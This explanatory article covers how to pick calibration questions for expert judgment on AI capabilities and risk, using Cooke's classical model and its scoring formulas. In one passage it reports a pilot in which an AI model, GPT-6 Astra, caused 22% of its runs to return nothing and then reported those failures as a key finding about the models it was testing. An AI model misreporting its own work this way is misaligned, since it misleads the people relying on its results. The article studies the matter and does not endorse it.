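# Finding calibration questions for expert judgment on AI capabilities and risk

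## What calibration questions do and how answers become weights

Analysts use calibration questions to measure how well experts judge their own uncertainty. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, and the experts do not. These questions are part of expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts when data are lacking. Nuclear regulators, volcanologists and public health agencies have relied on it for decades. People who study AI also have reason to want it, because nobody can look up the answers to many of the questions they care about, and the experts disagree widely.

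In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists chosen for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute recruited for disagreement, so the gap probably overstates the spread in the field, but it shows how much the result depends on the way an analyst combines the answers. Weighting the two groups equally gives about 10%, while giving the sceptical group nine-tenths of the weight gives about 2%. No one can check either group's forecast now, and an analyst choosing weights can't wait until 2100.

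The target question is the one the organisers convened the panel to answer, in this case the chance of catastrophe. Calibration questions are also called seed questions, and the true value for a seed question is called its realisation. Performance weighting weights experts' answers by their scores on the seed questions. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s and set out in a 1991 book. It is named by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. When *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed the model's use, 45 expert panels had answered seed questions, on subjects from space debris to the Montserrat volcano.

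### The percentile format

In the classical model, experts answer each seed or target question by giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true value. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the 5th percentile, an even chance of being above or below the 50th (the median), and a 5% chance of being above the 95th, so the outer two percentiles enclose a 90% range.

For a study of foodborne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The correct answer to this seed question was 200, which would fall between the median and the 95th percentile for an expert who gave 40, 150 and 600 as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report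 that the plain average of the 48 medians was 533. According to Cooke's account of the same study in the magazine Resources, combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90% range from 1 to 4,769. Performance weighting gave a median of 230 and a range from 60 to 350. This example shows how the weighting works but is weak evidence of its accuracy, because Cooke chose it as an illustration and the beef question was one of the 14 seeds that set the weights.

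Percentiles also let an analyst compare answers in different units. A miss of 100 beef samples and a miss of three months on a product launch can't be added together, but the analyst can check whether each true value fell inside the expert's range. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' point forecasts (single guesses) have very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses are fairly common, and averages of such numbers may not stabilize as more experts join.

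### Computing the calibration score

Suppose an expert $e$ answers $M$ seed questions. On each seed, the three percentiles cut the line of possible values into four intervals. If the expert's percentiles are accurate, realisations should fall into these intervals with probabilities

$$p = (p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4) = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

The analyst counts where the realisations actually fell. Let $n_k(e)$ be the number in interval $k$, and $s_k(e) = n_k(e)/M$ the corresponding share. The distance between the observed shares and the expected ones is the relative information (statisticians also call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

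$$I(s(e), p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k(e)\, \ln \frac{s_k(e)}{p_k},$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and an empty interval contributes zero. It equals zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they drift apart.

Multiplying by $2M$ gives a test statistic. If the expert's percentiles are accurate and the seeds are independent of one another, $2M\,I(s(e),p)$ follows, for large $M$, a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must sum to one). The calibration score is the probability that such a variable comes out at least as large as the value observed:

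$$\mathrm{Cal}(e) = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2M\, I(s(e), p)\right).$$

This score is a p-value, which any spreadsheet can compute. A score near 1 means the observed pattern is about what an accurate expert would produce, and a score near 0 means an accurate expert would almost never produce it. Cooke and Goossens stress that the model uses the p-value to measure how far the data support the expert's probabilities, not to reject experts as a significance test would.

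Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For Expert A, the numbers of true values that fall in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. For Expert B, whose ranges are too narrow, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3.

| Interval | Expected count | A: count | A: $s_k \ln(s_k/p_k)$ | B: count | B: $s_k \ln(s_k/p_k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
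| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95th | 0.5 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Sum, $I(s,p)$ | | | 0.044 | | 0.751 |
| $2M\,I(s,p)$ | | | 0.89 | | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.0018 |

A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because an interval can't contain half a realisation. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds.

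Small differences in score mean little. If one of A's realisations moved from the third interval to the bottom one, making the counts 2, 4, 3 and 1, the score would fall from 0.83 to about 0.31. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who scored 0.39 instead of 0.83, partly because some medians equalled the true value and the counting rule puts exact hits in the lower interval. The score does not reward medians for being close to the true value. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with only ten seeds, so Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, consider it good only for detecting large differences between experts.

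A test with ten seeds is also rather lenient. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four times out of ten, twice on each side, still scores about 0.10, although a well-calibrated expert would miss that often only about one time in eighty. Given that leniency, the record of real experts looks worse. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% fell below 0.05, the conventional threshold of statistical testing. In 49 later studies with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues found about three-quarters below the same line. These were specialists answering questions from their own fields. In 6,761 of the later forecasts, Nane and Cooke found that the true values bunched at the very low and very high percentiles, as they do with ranges like B's.

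### Turning scores into weights

An expert could protect their calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore also computes an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution.

For each seed $j$, the analyst finds the smallest interval $[L_j, U_j]$ that contains every expert's percentiles and the realisation, then extends it, usually by 10% of its length on each side:

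$$L_j^* = L_j - 0.1\,(U_j - L_j), \qquad U_j^* = U_j + 0.1\,(U_j - L_j).$$

The expert's percentiles $q_5$, $q_{50}$ and $q_{95}$ divide this wider range into four pieces. Let $r_{jk}(e)$ be the share of the range that piece $k$ occupies, so that $r_{j2}(e) = (q_{50} - q_5)/(U_j^* - L_j^*)$, for example. The information score on seed $j$, and its average over all the seeds, are

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j(e) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{r_{jk}(e)}, \qquad \mathrm{Inf}(e) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{Inf}_j(e).$$

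On a range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, and the wider 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. A skewed answer of 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, despite its wider range, because the expert has put 45% of the probability into two units. The usual advice is to use a logarithmic scale when answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, as guesses about training compute (the amount of computation used to train an AI model) easily can.

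The combined score multiplies the two measures and sets the result to zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off $\alpha$. Dividing by the panel's total gives the weight:

$$\mathrm{CS}(e) = \mathrm{Cal}(e) \times \mathrm{Inf}(e) \times \mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{Cal}(e) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\mathrm{CS}(e)}{\sum_{i} \mathrm{CS}(i)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all experts $i$ on the panel. The panel's answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, $F(x) = \sum_e w(e)\,F_e(x)$, where $F_e(x)$ is the probability expert $e$ assigns to the true value being at most $x$. To get $F_e$ from three percentiles, the analyst spreads the probability evenly within each interval.

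Calibration affects the product of the two scores much more than information does. Suppose B's narrow ranges give an average information score of 2.0 and A's give 1.0. With no cut-off, A's combined score is 0.83 and B's is 0.0036, so A gets 99.6% of the weight. B would need an information score about 460 times A's to get equal weight, but the 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's data have information scores only between 0.25 and 3.81. In practice, information scores mainly separate experts with similar calibration.

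The cut-off need not be 0.05. In the standard version, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as a possible $\alpha$, drops everyone below it, recomputes the weights and scores the resulting combination on the seeds as if it were one more expert. The analyst then uses the $\alpha$ whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information. This can give one expert all the weight, as happened in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Experts with zero weight still have some effect, since their percentiles help to set the range $[L_j, U_j]$. A variant called item weights replaces $\mathrm{Inf}(e)$ with the expert's information score on the particular question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one target loses influence only on that target.

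Cooke uses a cut-off to give experts a reason to answer honestly. With it, the weights form a strictly proper scoring rule in the long run, meaning that over many seeds experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. Critics reply that the calibration score alone is not proper and that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seeds. Calleo (2026) summarises these objections in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. The formula is also in some tension with the advice that goes with it. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference between calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39, yet if two experts with those scores are both above the cut-off and have equal information scores, the formula gives the first more than twice the weight of the second.

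### Do seeds predict targets?

All of this assumes that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the target questions. Hanea and Nane list this among the model's main assumptions. Cooke and Goossens ask whoever commissioned the study to choose whether an expert who was overconfident and wrong wherever the truth was known should have as much say on the target as one who was accurate and informative. Most people would say no. But this argument holds only if the differences between experts are real and persist. Analysts can rarely test whether they carry over to the target questions, because they turn to experts when they cannot observe the target.

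Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts' scores are noise. For each of their 49 panels, they randomly shuffled the answers to every seed question among the experts, 1,000 times. If good scores were luck, the best real expert would beat 70% of the top scorers from the shuffles in about 15 of the 49 panels. That happened in 31. In another test, they computed weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined judgments on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels. This is good evidence that the skill is real, but it only shows that skill persists across questions on the same subject, answered in the same sitting. The team estimates that noise might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

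In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Nane and Cooke recorded the percentile of each expert's distribution at which each true value fell. Differences between questions explained about 55% of the variation in those percentiles, while differences between experts explained under 2%. Which experts look well calibrated may therefore depend a good deal on which questions the analyst picks.

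The assumption is harder to defend for AI than for most subjects. Cooke and Goossens hold that a problem suits expert judgment only if there are relevant theories and measurements close to the quantity nobody can measure. Their example is toxicity in humans. No one will run the experiments on people, but laboratories have run them on other species, and an analyst can build calibration questions from those results. Some AI targets also have closely related measurements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes forecasts of US cybercrime losses in 2031, and the FBI publishes a figure for these losses every year. The same survey asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but the nearest measurements are only distantly related to that outcome. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) observes that there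 is little empirical evidence for such estimates, so experts often rely on best guesses.

The catastrophe question also requires the probability of a single event, while the classical model, as analysts normally use it, scores ranges for continuous quantities. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that skill at one kind of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at stating percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. So a good score on ranges for test results may be little help in deciding whether to trust one person's 20% or another's 0.12%.

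Unexpectedly fast progress in AI also tends to affect many seeds at once. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured in the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours and that the median expert forecast 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems), had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI improves faster than an expert expected, that expert's ranges for ten different benchmarks may all turn out too low, and Calleo shows that such shared shocks can give even a perfectly calibrated expert a very poor score. Ten seeds about one year's benchmarks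 could then provide little more evidence than a single question about how fast AI would improve that year.

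## Matching calibration questions to the question that matters

Before looking for seed questions, an analyst has to work out what an expert must think about to answer the target question. Suppose the target is the share of a bookkeeper's work that AI will do by 2029. An expert needs a view on how fast the models are improving, how much of the work is easy to check, and how many mistakes an employer will tolerate. If all the seeds are about model releases, the experts who follow model releases will get the most weight, even if they know nothing about bookkeeping. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, want seeds that resemble the target as closely as possible, but most of the difficulty is in deciding which resemblances matter.

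### Subject and timing

Analysts sort seeds by subject and by timing. A domain seed comes from the same subject as the target question, and an adjacent seed comes from a related one. A retrospective seed already has an answer when the expert replies, while the answer to a prospective seed becomes known only afterwards. (The older terms are retrodiction and prediction.) Hanea and Nane rank the four combinations:

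| | Prospective | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

The timing of a calibration question depends on when people can learn the answer, not on when the event took place. In Hanea and Nane's example of the best kind of calibration question, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The calibration questions are about the percentages for 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish in December 2019.

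They define a subject narrowly. Confidential reports on past outbreaks in certain Dutch provinces supply domain seeds if the target is the number of Salmonella infections in those provinces, but adjacent seeds if the target is the number for the whole country. By that standard, many questions that look like domain seeds for AI are adjacent. For example, a seed about AI's performance on one set of freelance projects is a domain seed for a forecast about those projects, but only an adjacent seed for a forecast about remote work in general.

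Goossens and Cooke define domain seeds a little differently, by the experts' field instead of the target's. The two definitions match when all the panelists are toxicologists, but an AI panel may include machine learning researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have no field in common. When a target draws on several disciplines, Hanea and Nane recommend balancing the seeds across them, or using separate panels with their own seeds if there is money for them. They add that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to adjacent subjects.

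For AI, a retrospective domain seed usually looks safer than a prospective adjacent one, though the ranking doesn't decide between them. An analyst can supervise the session to stop experts looking up answers, but can't fix a seed afterwards if it tested the wrong skill.

Calibration questions that closely match the question of interest can be hard to score if their answers aren't yet known. In a joint US and European study of nuclear accidents, a panel on long-term health effects answered eight calibration questions, or seeds, about results that researchers had yet to obtain from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. These seeds matched the panel's subject very closely. But when Goossens and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights, they gave scores for every panel with seeds except this one.

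### Format and reasoning

Hanea and Nane want seeds in exactly the same format as the target, so if the target calls for percentiles of a quantity, the seeds should too. They also advise against mixing quantities and yes/no events in one study, because the classical model scores the two differently.

Units also matter, because an expert used to thinking about a ratio will struggle with questions about its inverse. For example, people who buy access to AI models know the price per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so an analyst who asks them for tokens per dollar will partly be testing their arithmetic.

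Two other formats that are common in AI also cause trouble with percentiles. The first is a percentage close to its limit. If the best models already score 98% on a benchmark, many experts will put their 95th percentile at 100%, which the method does not allow. The second is a small count. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert whose median for the number of diseased reefs among ten is one. The only lower whole number is zero, but giving zero as the 5th percentile implies a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. An analyst who asks how many of 11 tasks a model will complete faces the same problem.

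A seed question should also make the expert reason. Hanea and Nane warn against testing memory for facts, and want questions that make experts combine several uncertainties, as the target question will. "In which month did the company release the model?" only tests memory. To answer "What share of the model's first thousand business customers still paid for it six months later?", an expert has to judge the model's quality, its competitors and the habits of corporate buyers.

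They also want seeds to be as diverse as possible, which seems to conflict with close resemblance. Goossens and Cooke describe a Dutch study of toxic gases and other poisons that offers a way to have both. The targets were the concentrations that would kill 10%, 50% and 90% of people who inhaled a substance for 30 minutes. The analysts divided poisoning into five aspects: how fast the body absorbs and clears the substance, which reactions it sets off, which organs it reaches, how those organs fail, and what symptoms follow. They then looked for animals and other poisons that shared at least one of these aspects with the human case. The ten seeds for ammonia covered all five aspects, while the nine for hydrogen fluoride covered only absorption and symptoms.

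This is a sensible way to choose seeds, though the study does not prove that better coverage gives better answers. The analysts obtained a usable relation between dose and deaths for three of the five substances. They failed for hydrogen fluoride, but also for a pesticide whose seeds had covered every aspect.

### A capability by a date

Capability forecasts have the most domain seeds of the AI targets considered here. Suppose the target is the share of freelance projects that AI agents will complete to a paying client's standard by the end of 2028. The Remote Labor Index measures this on real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, where human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Later,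 GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

A good seed would be the result for a model that the evaluators have tested but not yet reported on. The expert would have to consider how much better the model is, how much the software around it helps, and how strict the evaluators are. The published results would also have made good seeds before anyone could look them up.

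The same model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be a poor seed for this target. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining results from many benchmarks into one number. The score is easy to obtain and clearly related to capability, but doing well on benchmarks is different from doing a job.

Epoch has measured that gap on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do and judged the results against the standard for employees. None of the models met it, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. An expert who knew those scores exactly would still not have known from them whether the models could do the work.

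A round in October had a similar result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra led on the index by 166 to 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so even among benchmarks the overall number is a poor guide to which model is better at a particular kind of work.

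Hong and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A score of 65% is the share of grading criteria that the work met, not the share of the job that AI can do. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it.

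The evidence is thin. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, and all of them came from one research organisation. Results for a few leading models are also weak evidence of how closely benchmark scores correlate with performance on real work across a wider range of models, since much weaker models presumably do worse at both. So when the target is practical work, benchmark scores are best treated as adjacent seeds. They have some value, but not enough to determine the experts' weights on their own. If the target is itself a benchmark score, they are domain seeds.

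### The extra harm an AI system enables

Now suppose the target is how many more US hospitals will have to shut down because of cyberattacks in 2028 than would if attackers had no AI agents. The expert has to compare shutdowns with and without these agents. At the end of 2028, an analyst could count the actual shutdowns, but nobody will ever observe how many would have happened without the agents, so the difference can't be counted.

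The FBI's annual figure for cybercrime losses is a poor seed for this target, because an expert could get it right by extending last year's trend, without any view on how much of the harm is due to AI. It would be a domain seed for a forecast of total losses.

A better seed question would come from an unpublished trial in which beginners try to break into a practice computer network, half with an AI model and half with only a search engine. The analyst would ask the expert for percentiles of the difference between the two groups' success rates. To answer, the expert has to think about what the attackers could have done without the model. The target question also depends on this, but a count of attacks leaves it out.

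Analysts in another Dutch study that Goossens and Cooke describe took a similar approach. They wanted to estimate the failure rates of various activities at chemical plants, such as running a continuous reactor, relative to the failure rate of storage tanks. No data existed on these, so they based the seed questions on equipment failures from reference books instead. They phrased most of the questions as comparisons, for example between two similar pieces of equipment, so the experts had to make the same kind of judgment as in the main study, though on an adjacent subject.

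The trial still only partly matches the target. Attackers also have to choose victims, avoid detection and cause enough damage to close a hospital, while defenders get AI too. An analyst could divide an attack into steps, as the toxicologists did with poisoning, and look for a seed question about each one. At most some of these steps have been tested in trials, and trials are expensive, so there will be far fewer domain seeds than capability seeds.

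### The probability of a catastrophe

There are no domain seeds in the strict sense for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, because no such event has happened. Analysts studying a parasite that had only recently begun to infect a species of oyster could at least draw seeds from other pairings of parasite and oyster. Past pandemics and wars resemble an AI catastrophe much less than those pairings resembled the one being studied.

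Format is a further problem because the target is the probability of a single event. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) suggest turning a probability into a relative frequency where possible. For example, an expert can give percentiles for the share of 1,000 similar machines that will fail, and someone can later count the failures. A unique event offers no such count, so if an expert says its chance is between 1% and 10%, no observation could show that range to be too narrow. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for a range because they consider it plausible, though insufficiently tested, that giving one helps experts think. They would use only the best estimate in the analysis.

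Seeds in the right format would therefore be questions about whether an event happens. A good candidate is "Before the end of next year, will a developer report that one of its models ran for more than a day on computers outside the company's control?" To answer, experts have to consider what the model can do, whether safeguards fail and how quickly people respond, which are also issues in many accounts of catastrophe. It is still an adjacent seed, because there is no record of the last steps, from a loss of control to deaths on a huge scale, on which to base a question.

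The median probability of extinction in the next survey of AI researchers would be a poor calibration question. It would test how well the expert predicts colleagues' opinions, even though it appears to be about AI risk and its answer is a probability. Someone could predict those opinions very well while knowing nothing about whether they are right.

Even a good seed about a rare event gives little information on its own. If an expert gives each of a series of independent events a 5% chance and none of them happens, it takes 59 questions before that outcome has less than a 5% probability by the expert's own figures. Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used the classical model's version for events, which needs many more seeds than the version for percentiles.

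There is precedent for using no seed questions. One panel in the nuclear accident study had none for its 505 questions about radioactive material that has settled on the ground.

### Checking a candidate seed

An analyst can put these questions to each candidate, preferably with the help of one or two specialists who will not sit on the panel:

- Which step in answering the target does the seed exercise? If the analyst can't name one, reject it.
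- Could someone with no insight into the target still do well, by extending a trend or knowing what colleagues think? If so, reject it or rewrite it.
- Does it have the same format as the target, in units the experts use? Rewrite it if not.
- Could a well-read expert simply remember the answer? Reject it.
- Does the expert have to weigh more than one uncertainty? If not, look for a harder question on the same subject.
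- Will the answer stay the same? Lee gives Fable 5.1 an index score of 164 and Mantell and Stewart give it 166, so a question about that index has to name the publication and the date.
- Is it a domain or an adjacent seed? Accept an adjacent one only with a written reason why the same skill should matter for the target, and publish the reason with the question.

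## Whether good calibration in one subject carries over to another

An analyst who uses seeds from outside the target's subject assumes that experts keep their calibration when the subject changes. If that is true, the analyst could weight the experts on an AI panel using a quiz about rivers and city populations, and most of the work of matching seeds to targets would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the analyst needs seeds about AI, and without them has no good reason to give one expert more weight than another.

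### Two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

Calibration may be a general trait, a habit of setting sensible ranges that has little to do with what the expert knows. If so, people who remember how often they have been surprised would widen their ranges on questions about both rivers and training compute. Everyone might do worse in an unfamiliar subject, but the best-calibrated experts in one subject would still tend to be the best calibrated in another.

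Calibration may instead be specific to a subject. To set a good range, experts must know how far off their guesses usually are, and perhaps they learn this only by guessing in that subject and seeing the results. A researcher may have found that their forecasts of benchmark scores are usually within five points, but have no idea how far off their forecasts of hospital shutdowns would be. The ranking of experts by calibration would then change from subject to subject.

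These predictions are hard to test because short tests are noisy. Suppose experts' 90% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between experts. On a ten-question test, luck would add about as much variation to the scores as the real differences between experts do, so two such tests would correlate at only about 0.5 even if calibration carried over completely from one subject to another. A correlation of 0.3 between a geography quiz and an AI quiz could therefore mean that calibration is partly specific to the subject, or just that the quizzes are short.

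To separate the two, an analyst needs the same people to take two tests in one subject and a third in another. Let $\sigma_g^2$ be the variance of the part of the hit rate that an expert carries into every subject, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of the part peculiar to one subject, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance due to luck. If the tests are equally long and the variances are the same in both subjects, the expected correlations are

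$$r_{\text{same}} = \frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad r_{\text{different}} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \frac{r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}.$$

Dividing the correlation across subjects by the correlation within a subject cancels out the luck and gives the share of the lasting differences between experts that is general. This ratio should be near 1 if calibration is a general trait and near 0 if it is specific to each subject. With correlations of 0.5 within a subject and 0.3 across subjects, about 60% of the lasting differences would be general.

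### Confidence, calibration and accuracy

Much of the evidence people cite on this question concerns confidence or accuracy rather than calibration. Confidence is how narrow an expert's ranges are, or how close their probabilities are to 0% or 100%, and an analyst can measure it without knowing any answers. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Accuracy is how close the estimates are to the truth.

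In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) score these qualities separately for yes/no events. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. The average Brier score is the sum of two terms, one for calibration and one for how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones.

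Suppose half of 100 events will happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives half the events a 95% chance and the other half a 5% chance, and is right 85% of the time in each half. This forecaster is overconfident, with a calibration term of 0.01, but has a much better (lower) Brier score of about 0.14. An analyst who selected for calibration alone would therefore choose the less accurate forecaster.

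Any of these qualities could be stable without the others. Someone whose ranges always extend 20% either side of their best guess is equally confident about everything. If their guesses are usually within 10% of the right answer in geography but off by 50% in AI, their ranges are too wide for geography and too narrow for AI. So even if a study found that confidence is a lasting personality trait, an analyst still couldn't use a geography quiz to find the experts with good ranges for AI.

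Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the measurable qualities of expert judgments have no clear relationship to one another. If they are right, the analyst has to decide which quality the panel needs before asking whether it carries over to another subject.

### An experiment with irrelevant seeds

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021) provide the most direct evidence on weights in *What is a Good Calibration Question?* They built classical-model weights from sets of seed questions that included many "irrelevant" ones, which analysts would ordinarily consider outside the target's subject. They then compared the weighted combinations with equal weighting on questions not used to set the weights.

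Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the classical model's combined score, but not on calibration. Weights based on irrelevant seed questions performed about as well as weights based on relevant ones. However, the experts could not adapt their knowledge across very different subjects. Hemming and colleagues still recommend equal weights for analysts who can't find relevant seed questions.

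At first this advice seems to contradict the results. If irrelevant seeds work as well as relevant ones, why not use them?

The weights did not improve calibration, so the gain in the combined score probably came from narrower distributions. An analyst can get narrower distributions without finding better experts. If ten experts each give a 90% range 20 units wide, with medians spaced evenly from 0 to 90, the equal-weighted combination has a 90% range about 90 units wide. Giving all the weight to one expert chosen at random reduces that width to 20.

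A lottery would often pick someone badly wrong, though, which would worsen the combined score. The weights in the experiment may therefore have helped, for example by removing the worst experts, and perhaps seed questions from any subject are good enough for that. This would be a much weaker kind of transfer than the general hypothesis predicts.

Experts' trouble with distant subjects can change their weights even if they all get worse together and keep the same ranking, because the calibration score falls by a growing factor as misses accumulate. Suppose two experts answer ten seeds in their own field, one with eight hits and the other with six, and their misses are split evenly between the two sides. Their calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.10, so with equal information scores and no cut-off the better one gets about 8 times the weight. If both get two fewer hits on an unfamiliar subject,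 the gap between them is still two hits, but the better one now gets about 56 times the weight.

Hemming and colleagues also found that in-sample validation, which scores the weighted combination on the same seeds that set the weights, did not accurately predict out-of-sample performance on irrelevant questions. Most analysts rely on this check because they have no other questions with known answers. If their seeds are irrelevant, they could get a reassuring result and never learn that the weights are poor.

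The main argument for equal weights is therefore that nobody could justify the alternative, not that irrelevant seed questions did measurable damage. Someone who mainly wants a narrower range could reasonably read the experiment as support for unequal weights. For AI risk, that preference seems a mistake, because a range that is narrower but no better calibrated gives decision makers false precision.

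The results for relevant seeds aren't especially good either, as weights based on them didn't improve calibration over equal weights. Finding no appreciable difference between two sets of weights also doesn't show that they are equally good. Hemming and colleagues note limitations in their study and ask for more research on how the type of question affects the weights.

### Forecasting tournaments

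Tournaments provide far more data, though mostly about accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. They describe growing evidence that forecasters with a record of high accuracy tend to stay accurate, and in their own data intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. In a talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho list calibration, intelligence and coherence (whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another) among the predictors of accuracy, but say that past accuracy is a better predictor than any of these.

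This is weaker support for general seeds than it appears, because the questions in a tournament have a lot in common. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues took part in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, and analysed answers from 150 participants to 155 questions. The questions covered political, economic and military events and usually resolved within 12 months. One asked whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. A person can prepare for all such questions by following the news and asking how often similar events have happened. From the third year, the team put the previous year's best performers into a separate group, without telling them, to see whether past performance was a guide to later performance, and Hanea and colleagues argue that it can be.

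That is good evidence that skill carries over from Turkish politics to oil prices when the format stays the same. It is weaker evidence that skill carries over from a news quiz to the century-long forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or from trivia to software benchmarks.

How volatile a quantity is may matter more than its subject. Some forecasters do relatively well when the quantity they are predicting is stable and others when it is volatile, and they tend to keep this pattern when they switch to another quantity. An expert who did well on seed questions from a stable period might therefore do badly on a volatile target in the same subject.

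Tournaments also have many more questions than a typical panel. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the 2011 tournament, estimates in the newsletter *Telling the Future* that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to build that record. The panels described earlier had between 8 and 16 seeds, although a range for a quantity carries more information than a yes/no forecast.

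### Short tests of forecasting skill

Because tournaments take a long time, the Forecasting Research Institute has looked for tests that identify good forecasters in about an hour. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a set of tests that produced 20 scores. The tests included number series, pattern puzzles and a test of denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10. The same people forecast 15 quantities from economics, politics and entertainment by giving percentiles, as experts do in the classical model.

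Overall performance on the tests had a correlation of 0.71 with forecasting accuracy in the first study, and about 0.67 in a second study with 1,194 people and 36 questions. (The published figures are negative because a lower forecasting score is better.) The full set of tests took about 103 minutes, but a 17-minute selection still had a correlation of 0.61 in the first study.

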